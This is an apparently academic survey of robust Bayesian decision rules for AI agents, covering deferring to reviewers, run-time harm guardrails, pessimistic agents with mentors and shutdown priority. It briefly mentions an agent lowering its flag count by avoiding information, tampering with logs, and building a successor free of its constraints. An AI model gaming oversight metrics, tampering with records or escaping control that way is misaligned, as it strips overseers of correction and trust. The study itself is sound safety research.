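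This is an example of dilation, in which every possible result of a test widens the range of probabilities around the original one. In *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, Obradović and Ziegler (2026) prove that a medical test causes dilation exactly when the study of its accuracy leaves open both that it is uninformative and that it is informative. Using data from an influential study that had recommended chest CT scans as a test for COVID-19, they could not rule out dilation. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern describe an extreme case in which an agent knows how often an event happens overall but nothing about how it relates to a signal. After the agent updates every prior on the signal, the event could have any probability from 0 to 1, and the agent would have done better to ignore the signal.

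Iskandar proves that a worst-case agent never loses from information if the agent can commit beforehand to a policy that ignores the information. In the scanner example, this commitment would preserve the 0.2, but the agent would still not benefit from the scan.

Another objection is that a single prior can determine the worst-case choice, so anyone who can add a prior to the class can veto an action. After 200 clean changes, applying the change is worth at least 0.55 under every prior with 10% contamination. If someone adds the prior Beta(5, 45) to the class, its posterior mean is 2%, and a worst-case agent hands over. The rule ignores how poorly that prior predicted the record, which had a probability of 0.025% under it, about 160 times lower than under the Jeffreys prior.

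A strict Bayesian would treat the disagreement as one more uncertainty and average over the priors in the class, using a second-order prior to weight them. Suppose the agent gives 90% to the Jeffreys prior and 10% to the uniform prior. It has to update these weights too. The probability of 50 clean changes was 8.0% under the Jeffreys prior and 2.0% under the uniform prior, so the weight on the uniform prior falls to 2.7%. The combined posterior mean is 1.006%, and the agent should hand over. If the uniform prior had started with a weight of less than about 8%, the agent should have applied the change.

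On this view the choice hardly matters, because applying the change would lose only 0.006 on average. This is useful information that neither the worst-case rule nor the regret rule provides. But the weights are also a prior, and anyone who doubted the original prior can doubt them too. Much of the dispute is about which side has the burden of proof. Bayesians see no good reason to complicate a theory that works with one prior, while their critics ask why a single set of numbers should represent what someone knows about, for example, an unprecedented event. For the software agent, a rough second-order average seems defensible, because engineers have experience with outage rates. It is harder to defend for a hypothesis such as that any change in policy will be punished permanently, because nobody has a basis for choosing between a weight of 1% and 5%.

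### Preferences that leave some comparisons open

The same dispute has recently come up in AI safety. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm that a robot in the off-switch game will always defer to a fully rational person. They also prove that when the person makes mistakes, the robot remains under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

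They then consider people who cannot rank two options. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting people say that the two are incomparable. Someone who must choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets this inconsistency as error, which can give it a reason to defer less.

In one example, a person judges options by two standards. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05, and another scores 9.10 and 8.88, so neither is better on both. Benavoli and colleagues would have the robot learn both standards and treat either option as acceptable. Their choice rules correspond to maximality and E-admissibility, with several utility functions in place of several priors. Unlike a tie, this lack of preference can survive a small improvement to one option. If both scores of the second option rose by 0.1, it would still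 be behind on the first standard, and the person would still have no preference. A robot that had inferred a single utility function from evenly split choices would expect the person to prefer the improved option.

This is a good argument against forcing people to make comparisons, but incomplete preferences do not make an agent safe by themselves. An agent that finds acting and handing over incomparable may do either unless it is also instructed to hand over in such cases. Benavoli and colleagues add an instruction of this kind for shutdown. The command to shut down takes absolute priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it.

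### When to defer and when to gather data

Handing over is a safe default in the software example because it is worth 0 under every prior. Suppose instead that the change closes a security hole and that review takes a day. If the chance of an attack on that day is between 0.1% and 2%, and an attack is worth -99, handing over is worth between -0.10 and -1.98. Applying the change is worth -0.46 at worst, so even a worst-case agent should apply it. Delay can also be harmful in medicine, where Obradović and Ziegler count postponed treatment among the possible drawbacks of a test. A designer who makes handing over the default should first check how much harm the delay could do under each prior in the class.

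Handing the decision to a reviewer helps if the reviewer can add something, such as records from comparable systems or permission to run a trial. A reviewer who has the same 50-change log and the same doubts faces the same range of -0.46 to +0.59.

Collecting more data is sometimes the better response, and a class of priors can help show whether it is worthwhile. The value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning the outage rate θ before choosing. For a single change after 50 clean ones, with 10% contamination, it lies between about 0.19 and 0.57. Under every prior in the class, a test that revealed θ would be worth running if it cost less than 0.19 and not worth running if it cost more than 0.57. Real tests reveal less, so only the upper limit applies to them.

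Iskandar applies this method to a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Whether the treatment was better than standard care depended on which evidence about its effect the analyst trusted. The value of perfect information was £329 per patient under the reference prior, but ranged from £84 to £514 across the class of priors. A funder who required at least £250 would have approved further research based on the reference figure alone, although other defensible priors put the value below that threshold.

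### Matching the rule to the decision

| Kind of decision | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| One option is tolerable under every prior, and a mistake with the other would be severe or permanent | Conditional Γ-minimax |
| Acting and waiting could both do serious harm | Γ-minimax regret, with the benchmark stated |
| Mistakes are small and soon become visible, and people have grounds for weighting the priors | Average over a second-order prior |
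| A reviewer who knows more than the agent can respond in time | E-admissibility or maximality, handing over if more than one action remains |
| An affordable test would settle the choice, and waiting for it does little harm | Test first, then choose |

The worst-case rule suits the first row because there the agent gives up a limited benefit to avoid a disaster. Some proposals for guardrails with proofs rely on the same reasoning. The rule also needs the most carefully chosen class of priors, since carelessly adding one prior can stop the agent from acting at all.

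Whoever deploys the agent should choose the rule, the class and the regret benchmark before seeing the results, as Iskandar recommends for the rule. An agent able to choose among these rules afterwards could justify either action after 50 clean changes.

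## Applying robust rules over many steps

An agent usually makes a long series of decisions and learns between them. If it uses a single prior, then after any observation it will still choose the action that its best advance plan prescribed, but if it uses a class of priors, its later choice can differ from the plan.

### When the plan and the action disagree

The earlier scanner example contains this conflict. The change has a 0.8% outage risk, so applying it is worth 0.2, and the scanner catches between 50% and 90% of harmful changes. Before the scan, the agent has four possible plans.

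| Plan | Value if the scanner catches 50% | Value if it catches 90% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the change whatever the scan shows | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Apply it only if there is no flag | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Apply it only if there is a flag | 0.10 | -0.22 | -0.22 |
| Always hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first plan has the best worst case. But after the scan, a worst-case agent hands over a flagged change, which is worth -0.43 at worst, and applies an unflagged one. By choosing the safest action at each step, it follows the second plan, which guarantees only half as much as the first.

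A Bayesian with a single estimate of the catch rate does not have this problem. If the estimate is above about 63%, the second plan is better beforehand and handing over is better after a flag. If it is lower, the first plan is better beforehand and applying the change is better after a flag.

The worst-case agent goes wrong because it assumes a different scanner depending on whether the change is flagged. After a flag, the worst case is a scanner that catches 90% of harmful changes, and without a flag it is one that catches 50%. Together, these assumptions imply an outage risk of about 1.1%, although the agent was certain that the risk was 0.8%.

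*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows that this is a general feature of conditional Γ-minimax, which takes the worst case after the data arrive. In Lim's example, a decision-maker considers adopting a policy studied in another population. The effect there was either -2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect at home is within 1 of that. The decision-maker believes the home effect is zero on average, so adopting the policy regardless of the data has a worst expected loss of 0. The data indicate the right sign with probability p. After bad news, the worst prior has home effects averaging -3 or 3, and after good news it has them averaging -1 or 1. Averaged over both kinds of news, the worst-case loss from adopting the policy is 2p - 1. This is 0.8 when p = 90%, and it rises as the study becomes more accurate.

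Lim's main theorem covers classes in which every prior gives the data the same probabilities. (The scanner comes close, since the chance of a flag is between 50% and 50.3%.) Averaging the sets of posteriors over the possible data then gives back the original class only if the class has one prior for whatever the data can reveal and, for each possible value of it, a separate set of priors for everything else. The earlier class for a monitor that misses outages has this structure, with its single prior for the recorded rate. Adding a belief that links the separate sets, such as a fixed average for the true rate, removes this structure.

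Lim concludes that agents should use conditional Γ-minimax only with classes of this kind. The agent's later action can still differ from its advance plan, but the agent no longer acts on beliefs about the unknown quantity that its class excluded. It also never values a more informative test less than a less informative one, which answers the objection that worst-case agents refuse free information.

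### Removing the conflict

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified a condition, rectangularity, that removes the conflict. A class of joint beliefs about the data and the unknowns is rectangular if the agent can combine any allowed probabilities for the data with any allowed posterior after each result. The worst case after a flag then doesn't restrict the worst case without one, and the best plan is to take the best action at each step.

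A designer can make any class rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but these bring in the unwanted beliefs. For the scanner, the enlarged class includes the belief in a 1.1% outage risk. Applying the change whatever the scan shows is then worth -0.12 at worst, and the agent plans from the start to hand over flagged changes. The agent is consistent only because it takes a more pessimistic view than the engineers who specified its class. Lim points out that rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives, so adding a second scanner could require a new class. A result by Andrew Ellis implies that the enlargement is hard to avoid. If every result is possible under every value of the unknown, a class of priors combined with one fixed likelihood is rectangular for an agent that sees the data first only if the class contains a single prior.

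The agent could instead commit to the plan it made beforehand. Lim treats this as the benchmark because it keeps the original priors and model. But the agent then needs a plan for every possible record, and 50 scans with two possible results each can produce about 10¹⁵ records. It must also carry out the plan even when the plan looks bad. A reviewer would reasonably question why the agent applied a flagged change when doing so violated the worst-case rule it was supposed to follow.

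Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of probabilities that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, changes what the agent remembers. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains, each member of the agent's set has an offset as well as a probability part. When the agent updates, the offset stores the expected value of its plan in the cases that did not occur. After a flag, the offset is 0.10 for a scanner that catches 50% and 0.42 for one that catches 90%. Applying the flagged change adds 0.10 for the first scanner and -0.22 for the second, so the total is 0.20 for both. Handing over adds nothing, so its worst-case total is 0.10. The agent therefore applies the change, as it planned to. It avoids both the conflict and the enlarged class, but its decision about a flagged change depends partly on what it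 would have gained without the flag.

Judging decisions one at a time can also make an agent miss guaranteed gains. Suppose one change is worth 15 if a database runs the new version and -10 if it runs the old one, and a second change is worth -10 on the new version and 15 on the old. Together they are worth 5 on either version. If the probability of the new version could be anything from 20% to 80%, each change alone is worth -5 at worst, so an agent that considers them separately hands over both. An agent with any single probability would apply at least one. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues from bets offered over time that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. A defender of sets of probabilities can reply that the agent should have planned for both changes together, but the agent can do this only if it knows the second change is coming.

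### Dilation

The standard example of dilation, in which every possible result widens the range of probabilities, uses two coins. One is fair, the other has an unknown bias, and the tosses are independent. The probability that they land on the same side is exactly 1/2, because whatever the second coin shows, the fair coin matches it half the time. Now suppose you see the fair coin land heads. The coins match only if the other one also landed heads, and the probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if the fair coin lands tails. (Seeing the biased coin instead would leave the probability at 1/2.)

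In a published reply to Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Constantinos Goutis argued that seeing the fair coin's result reveals uncertainty that was there all along, though it may seem to destroy precise knowledge. You never knew how a match depended on the result, but averaging over heads and tails hid this.

Something similar could easily happen to the software agent. Suppose each change is equally likely to go to either of two servers, and their average outage rate is 0.8%, but nobody knows each server's own rate. Before the agent learns which server will receive a change, applying it is worth 0.2 under every prior. Once the agent learns the server's name, that server's outage rate could be anything from 0 to 1.6%, so applying the change is worth between -0.6 and 1, depending on the prior. The check would therefore pass every change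 if it ran before the agent saw the name, but flag every change if it ran afterwards.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed that dilation occurs only when a class of priors leaves open whether two events are independent, and that the shape of the class matters more than its size, so choosing a small class does not prevent dilation. Among the usual neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution on an interval, only density-ratio classes never dilate, while an ε-contamination class dilates some event however small ε is. If the agent can observe fair coin tosses, every class that leaves any probability imprecise will dilate something. Classes with the structure Lim recommends do not dilate the quantities they describe, because their posterior ranges average back to the prior range.

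Dilation is less of a problem with ordinary statistical data. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that the probability of an interval of parameter values does not dilate if some possible data set would favour every value inside the interval over every value outside it. They advised robust Bayesians not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can persist in certain robust Bayesian models even as the amount of data grows without limit.

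Changing how the agent updates its class of priors can remove a particular case of dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares the usual prior-by-prior updating with other rules and finds that the same class can dilate under one rule but not another. However, some updates have the opposite fault of narrowing the range whatever the agent observes. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds higher-order confidences about the probabilities in the set, which effectively prevents dilation at the level where the agent acts. These confidences are close to the second-order prior that a strict Bayesian would use and are open to the same doubts.

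A check that runs after every observation should therefore record the range both before and after it. If the range has widened, the checker can test whether every other possible observation would have widened it too. If so, the widening comes from a missing piece of knowledge, such as how the outages divide between the servers, and this particular observation is not a warning sign. Investigating that gap once could settle thousands of later decisions. Operators should also avoid penalising an agent for the number of flags it raises, because an agent trained that way could lower its count by not looking up which server it is about to change.

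### How much a bad prior costs a learning agent

If an agent keeps learning, a bad prior may matter only for a while. Several results measure how much reward the agent loses in the meantime, usually as cumulative regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. Most of these results are for Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

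Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied the simplest case, with two actions and two hypotheses. Let p be the prior probability of the true hypothesis and T the number of steps. If p is small, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(T/p), so making p 100 times smaller multiplies the regret by ten. If p is close to 1, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to √((1 - p)T). They proved matching lower bounds, so better analysis could not improve these rates.

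In the hard case for a small p, the agent chooses between two actions, much like choosing between acting and handing over. The first succeeds slightly more than half the time if the true hypothesis holds and slightly less than half if the rival holds (53.5% and 46.5% when p = 1% and T = 10,000). The second succeeds exactly half the time under both, so the agent learns nothing from it. With these values, the agent needs about 460 tries of the first action to raise the odds on the true hypothesis from 1:99 to even, but at first it tries that action only once in 100 steps.

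Bad luck can lower p, the probability an agent currently assigns to the truth, but a large drop is unlikely. Liu and Li's proof uses the fact that the expected value of 1/p does not change as the agent learns. An agent that starts at 1% therefore has at most about a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.1%.

They also considered EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that keeps weights on a set of experts. If each hypothesis is an expert and the prior supplies the starting weights, EXP4's regret is at most of order

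KTγ + (1/γ) log(1/p)

where K is the number of actions and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Liu and Li chose γ to match Thompson sampling's benefit from a good prior, and EXP4 then depended on p in nearly the same way. Setting γ to 1/√T instead gives a bound of order √T(K + log(1/p)). With p = one in a million, log(1/p) is about 14, whereas √(1/p) is 1,000. An agent can therefore be much less sensitive to a bad prior if it gives up most of the advantage of a good one.

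Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, asked how the loss grows with the length of the task. Nature draws the environment from one prior and the agent uses another. If ε is the total variation distance between the priors, H the number of steps and B the range of average rewards across actions, using the wrong prior costs Thompson sampling at most

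2H²εB

One factor of H comes from the chance that the wrong prior changes what the agent does, which grows by at most 2ε per step. The other comes from the resulting loss, which can be up to B on every step once the agent's history has changed. With ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the bound is 0.2 over 10 steps and 20 over 100 steps, so it rises from 2% to 20% of the maximum reward. At 500 steps it reaches 100% and is uninformative.

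Simchowitz and colleagues showed that growth with H² is unavoidable in the worst case. Their worst case has far more actions than steps, so the agent runs out of time before it can learn which actions are good. This is consistent with the result that Thompson sampling eventually corrects any prior with some weight on the truth. A bad prior does the most harm on tasks long enough for errors to compound but too short for the agent to correct them.

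The bound covers algorithms whose behaviour changes smoothly with the posterior, including any that choose an action from a fixed number of posterior samples. It does not cover an agent that switches actions at an exact threshold, as the software agent does at 1%. It is also uninformative when the priors differ greatly. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are about 0.21 apart in total variation, so the bound is useless from the third step onward.

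Simchowitz and colleagues propose estimating the prior from earlier tasks of the same kind. When each action has a beta prior, the number of tasks needed to estimate it to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². If the tasks become twice as long, ε must be a quarter as large to keep the same bound on the total loss, which takes about 16 times as many earlier tasks. In a simulation with six actions in two highly correlated groups, an agent that learned only the average reward of each action performed much worse than one with the correct prior. An agent that also learned the correlations nearly matched the one with the correct prior after exploring for 5,000 tasks. A company that runs many copies of an agent might have enough tasks for this, provided they are of the same kind.

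### Learning with sets of probabilities

These agents start with precise probabilities. Each hypothesis could instead predict a set of probabilities, so that the agent learns the stable parts of its environment and prepares for the worst in the rest. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) develops this approach for repeated choices among actions.

In each round the agent picks an action and observes an outcome, which may contain more than the reward. A hypothesis assigns every action a credal set, meaning a closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick any distribution in the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen action, and may take into account everything that has happened so far. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true. An action's value is its lowest expected reward over its credal set:

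V(a) = min over P in the credal set of a of E_P[reward]

Regret after N rounds is N times the value of the best action, minus the agent's total expected reward in the worst case. For a broad class of hypotheses with a linear structure, Kosoy's algorithm keeps regret to order √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero as N grows.

One of Kosoy's examples is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split open. The algorithm learns the total from experience and needs no prior for the split, because it finds light settings that work for the worst one.

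Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a much wider range of problems, including tasks with many steps that start afresh each time. For such tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove a regret bound that grows with √T, where T is the number of tasks. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up that problem.

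The algorithm estimates the environment with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The market sets its forecasts so that total wealth stays constant. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning until it held more than the total wealth, which is impossible. Another bettor, a pessimistic one, profits if the market keeps forecasting too much reward. A separate rule then chooses actions that either earn nearly as much as the plausible hypotheses predict or help distinguish between those hypotheses.

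### Where the arbitrary choice goes

The bettors' starting wealth is a prior over hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy give half of it to the pessimist and divide nearly all the rest equally. With |𝓗| hypotheses and an allowed failure probability δ, the total estimation error is at most ln(2|𝓗|/δ). With δ = 1%, this bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million. The exact starting weights therefore matter fairly little, as they do for EXP4 with the cautious setting.

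The choice of hypotheses matters much more. Suppose the software agent can deploy changes by two routes. Route A has a steady outage rate of 0.2% and is worth 0.8 per change, while route B has a steady rate of 0.5% and is worth 0.5. If the agent's only true hypothesis is that A's rate varies between 0.2% and 0.6%, A is worth just 0.4 at worst. The guarantee is 0.5 per change, which the agent can meet by using route B forever. If someone adds the hypothesis that A's rate is always 0.2%, which is also true, low regret requires the agent to average close to 0.8, even though the routes are the same. The improvement may also take a long time, because a single change can be worth anything from -99 to 1. A regret of around 100√T over T changes would average less than the 0.3 difference per change only after about 100,000 changes.

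A designer can make the hypotheses too narrow or too broad. The guarantee requires at least one hypothesis to be true, so an agent whose hypotheses all rule out failures on the last day of the month loses the guarantee if they occur. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, but the highest reward it can guarantee is the 0 from handing over. Useful hypotheses lie in between, such as an outage rate of 0.5% on ordinary days with no prediction for the last day of the month. The agent also needs informative feedback. Kosoy notes that the regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis is only an inequality on the expected reward.

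This approach therefore moves most of the arbitrary choice from the prior into the hypotheses. This is still an improvement, because engineers can more easily debate whether an outage rate stays between 0.2% and 0.6% than whether to use Beta(1, 1) or Beta(0.5, 0.5). To check such an agent's sensitivity, they would add, remove, widen and narrow hypotheses and see how the guaranteed reward and the chosen action change. They would also have to examine the assumption that every round or task offers a fresh start. These settings make that assumption whichever hypotheses are chosen, and it is false for an agent that can do permanent damage.

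## Run-time safeguards that act on the worst plausible hypothesis

An agent that can do permanent damage needs a safeguard that works before it acts, so several designs build the sensitivity check into the agent or the software around it. Before each action, the system looks for a still-plausible hypothesis under which the action would go badly. If it finds one, it blocks the action or hands over control.

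### Bounding the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail of this kind. The paper compares it to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts its members' highest estimate of the chance of harm, it cannot understate the danger, whereas an average can, because lower estimates from the members who are wrong may pull it down.

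In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so the guardrail considers only those with enough posterior weight. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and retains the one in nth place, τₙ, if

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α [P(τ₁ | D) + ... + P(τₙ | D)]

where D is the data and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm under any retained theory, and it blocks the action if this estimate exceeds a limit C.

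Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 - δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, at any step or for any action. As in Liu and Li's analysis of Thompson sampling, the true theory's posterior weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. By Ville's 1939 inequality, the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. If it never does, it stays above α, so the guardrail always retains the true theory. The observations need not be independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it observes.

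The guarantee depends on the prior. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If the prior gave the true theory a weight of one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so setting α requires assuming a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight.

Suppose the software agent initially assigns equal probability to four possible outage rates: 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 5%. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0125. The table uses α = 0.012 and a 1% limit on the chance of an outage.

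| Clean changes | Posterior mean | Highest retained rate | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.79% | 5% | blocks the change |
| 100 | 0.49% | 2% | blocks the change |
| 220 | 0.32% | 0.5% | allows the change |

An agent that averaged over the four rates would start applying changes after 35 clean ones, while the guardrail makes it wait for 220. If the prior were split equally among the four rates and 1,020 others, all above 10%, α would have to be about 250 times smaller. But the wait would rise only to about 540 clean changes, because each one makes the 2% theory less probable relative to the better ones.

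Some theories never lose weight in this way, such as the theory that all earlier kinds of change were safe but the next kind will be harmful. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

They also give a cruder bound that doesn't need the retained set. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With 1,024 theories, one that has a posterior weight of 1% and predicts certain harm would give a bound of about 205, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The retained set gives much better bounds but is harder to approximate than the posterior.

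The guardrail may also help when records are faulty. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the log records harm. As long as the log is accurate, both make the same predictions, so their relative weights stay the same. If someone tampers with the log, the theory about the log will gain weight. But if α is small enough, the guardrail retains both theories until then, so it can block the first act of tampering, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

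### The exploding bandit

To test the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues used a bandit game with ten options, or arms. The agent can see each arm's ten yes-or-no features, but not the list of which features earn reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over them. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each reward also includes random noise with variance 1. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average reward are therefore also the most dangerous, as the most profitable options might be for a company whose profits conflict with safety.

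Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. The first used the retained set. The second used the single theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The guarantee for this method holds only for independent data, and only after an unknown number of observations. The third averaged the probability of harm over the whole posterior, and the fourth used the true probability. An episode ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

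The retained-set guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Reward rose with α up to a point, but under the loosest limit, C = 10%, it eventually fell because so many episodes ended early. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the one that averaged over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The single-theory guardrail was about as conservative as the retained-set guardrail with a low α.

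Even the guardrail with access to the true hypothesis allowed many explosions at C = 10%. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A software agent that accepts a 1% risk on each of 100 changes has a 63% chance of causing an outage. A designer therefore has to account for the number of decisions when setting the limit.

The useful values of α in the experiment were middling ones, far above those for which the theorem gives any guarantee. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 - 1,024α, which is below zero for any α above about 0.001. In practice the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem required, but mainly for the safer arms. When an arm's true chance of exploding was 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

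Later proposals use a separate predictor to estimate harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI, in which a model trained to predict rather than to pursue goals assesses each consequential action. In its example, before an agent can deploy a software patch, the surrounding software queries the predictor for the likely benefits and harms, and allows the deployment only if they meet preset thresholds.

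The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) compares the log-odds of harm if the agent acts with the log-odds if it abstains. If applying a patch raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by 2.3. If leaving a security hole open carries a 2% risk and patching it carries a 1% risk, patching lowers the log-odds by 0.7, so the guardrail should allow it. When abstaining is itself risky, the agent also needs a conservative default action. People define harm in ordinary language, and the predictor's posterior can include several interpretations of that definition.

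### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A guardrail can only reject actions that something else proposes. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent itself pessimistic. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a share β of its posterior, such as 95%, and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward over those models is highest. This is close to conditional Γ-minimax, with the posterior selecting the class.

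Such an agent avoids exploring, so it needs a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

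Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If E is such an event and a program can recognise it quickly enough, then with probability at least

1 - (1 - β)/(c w)

the agent never causes E for the first time. Only the mentor can. Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is the relative prior weight of an altered environment that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As with the threat in a dogmatic prior, the data cannot rule out the altered environment while E has not happened. If β is high enough, the altered environment stays among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero.

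Cohen and Hutter deliberately make the agent consider, for many possible events at once, the hypothesis that causing the event for the first time would be disastrous. This deters the agent from exploring, so they rely on the mentor to explore instead. The designers do not have to list the disasters they want to avoid, but the agent will be just as reluctant to cause a harmless or beneficial event for the first time.

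The amount of pessimism needed depends heavily on the prior. Suppose w is 1/1,024 and describing E takes ten extra bits, so c is also about 1/1,000. For a 95% guarantee, 1 - β must be at most about 0.00000005. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first would help. If this raised the weight of the true environment to one half, c would stay the same, but 1 - β could be as large as 0.00002.

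A pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is still very unlikely to take any action that the mentor would never take, so it is unlikely to improve on the mentor by inventing new actions.

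### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar behaviour from an agent that uses a single prior and maximises expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very bad reward of -L, which never occurs. Under this prior, an agent used to good rewards has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose.

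The agent estimates the value of its best policy on a scale where receiving reward r forever is worth r. If this value is -1 or less, a mentor takes the next action. When the agent otherwise expects full reward, the mentor takes over once the probability of receiving -L from then on reaches 2/(L + 1), which is about 0.2% for L = 1,000.

Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them. In the first main theorem, the probability that a takeover starts at step t is t^(-1/3), and the takeover lasts ln t/(6(1 - γ)) steps, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The theorem implies that the agent's expected future reward comes close to or exceeds that of the best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The mentors' share of the steps shrinks to zero, but this can take a long time. With γ = 0.99, each takeover around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps,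 and the mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. A designer could choose a schedule that reduces their share faster but would need a new proof.

Ebtekar and Cohen bound the handovers for safety separately. The expected number of steps at which the agent's value falls to -1 or below, over its whole lifetime, is at most

(L/(1 - γ)) ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The table gives this bound for γ = 0.99.

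| L | Probability of permanent -L that triggers a handover | Bound if w = 1/1,024 | Bound if w = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 69,000 | 138,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 693,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 693 million | 1.4 billion |

Making the prior weight of the truth, w, about a thousand times smaller only doubles the bound, because it depends on the logarithm of 1/w. The other two designs are much more sensitive to the prior. The choice of L matters more, since the bound is proportional to it. The actual number of handovers could be far below the bound.

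The second main theorem concerns novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen treat a moment as novel if a short program could read the agent's history and stop at exactly that point, for example "stop the first time someone deletes a production database". A universal prior gives some weight to worlds where everything changes at such a moment, and the possible reward of -L makes this weight matter. It follows that if

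L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that depends on the universal machine.

Each extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the required L, and therefore the bound on handovers. Protection against complicated disasters could require a very large number of handovers. A designer also cannot calculate the required L exactly, because nobody can compute K(E) in general and C depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. The agent may cause E itself once E has happened often enough, and a larger L raises how many precedents it needs. For example, a software agent might leave its first database migrations to an engineer and carry out later ones alone.

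This agent is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's and comes with rates of learning, and its safety bound does not depend on how complex the environment is. However, nobody can compute the agent exactly, and like the earlier one it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. If a result requires skill that no mentor has, the agent may never achieve it. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original could be unable to stop the successor.

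### Probability that goes missing

Universal priors also complicate pessimism, since their probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. This happens because some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it could equally well represent ignorance about what comes next.

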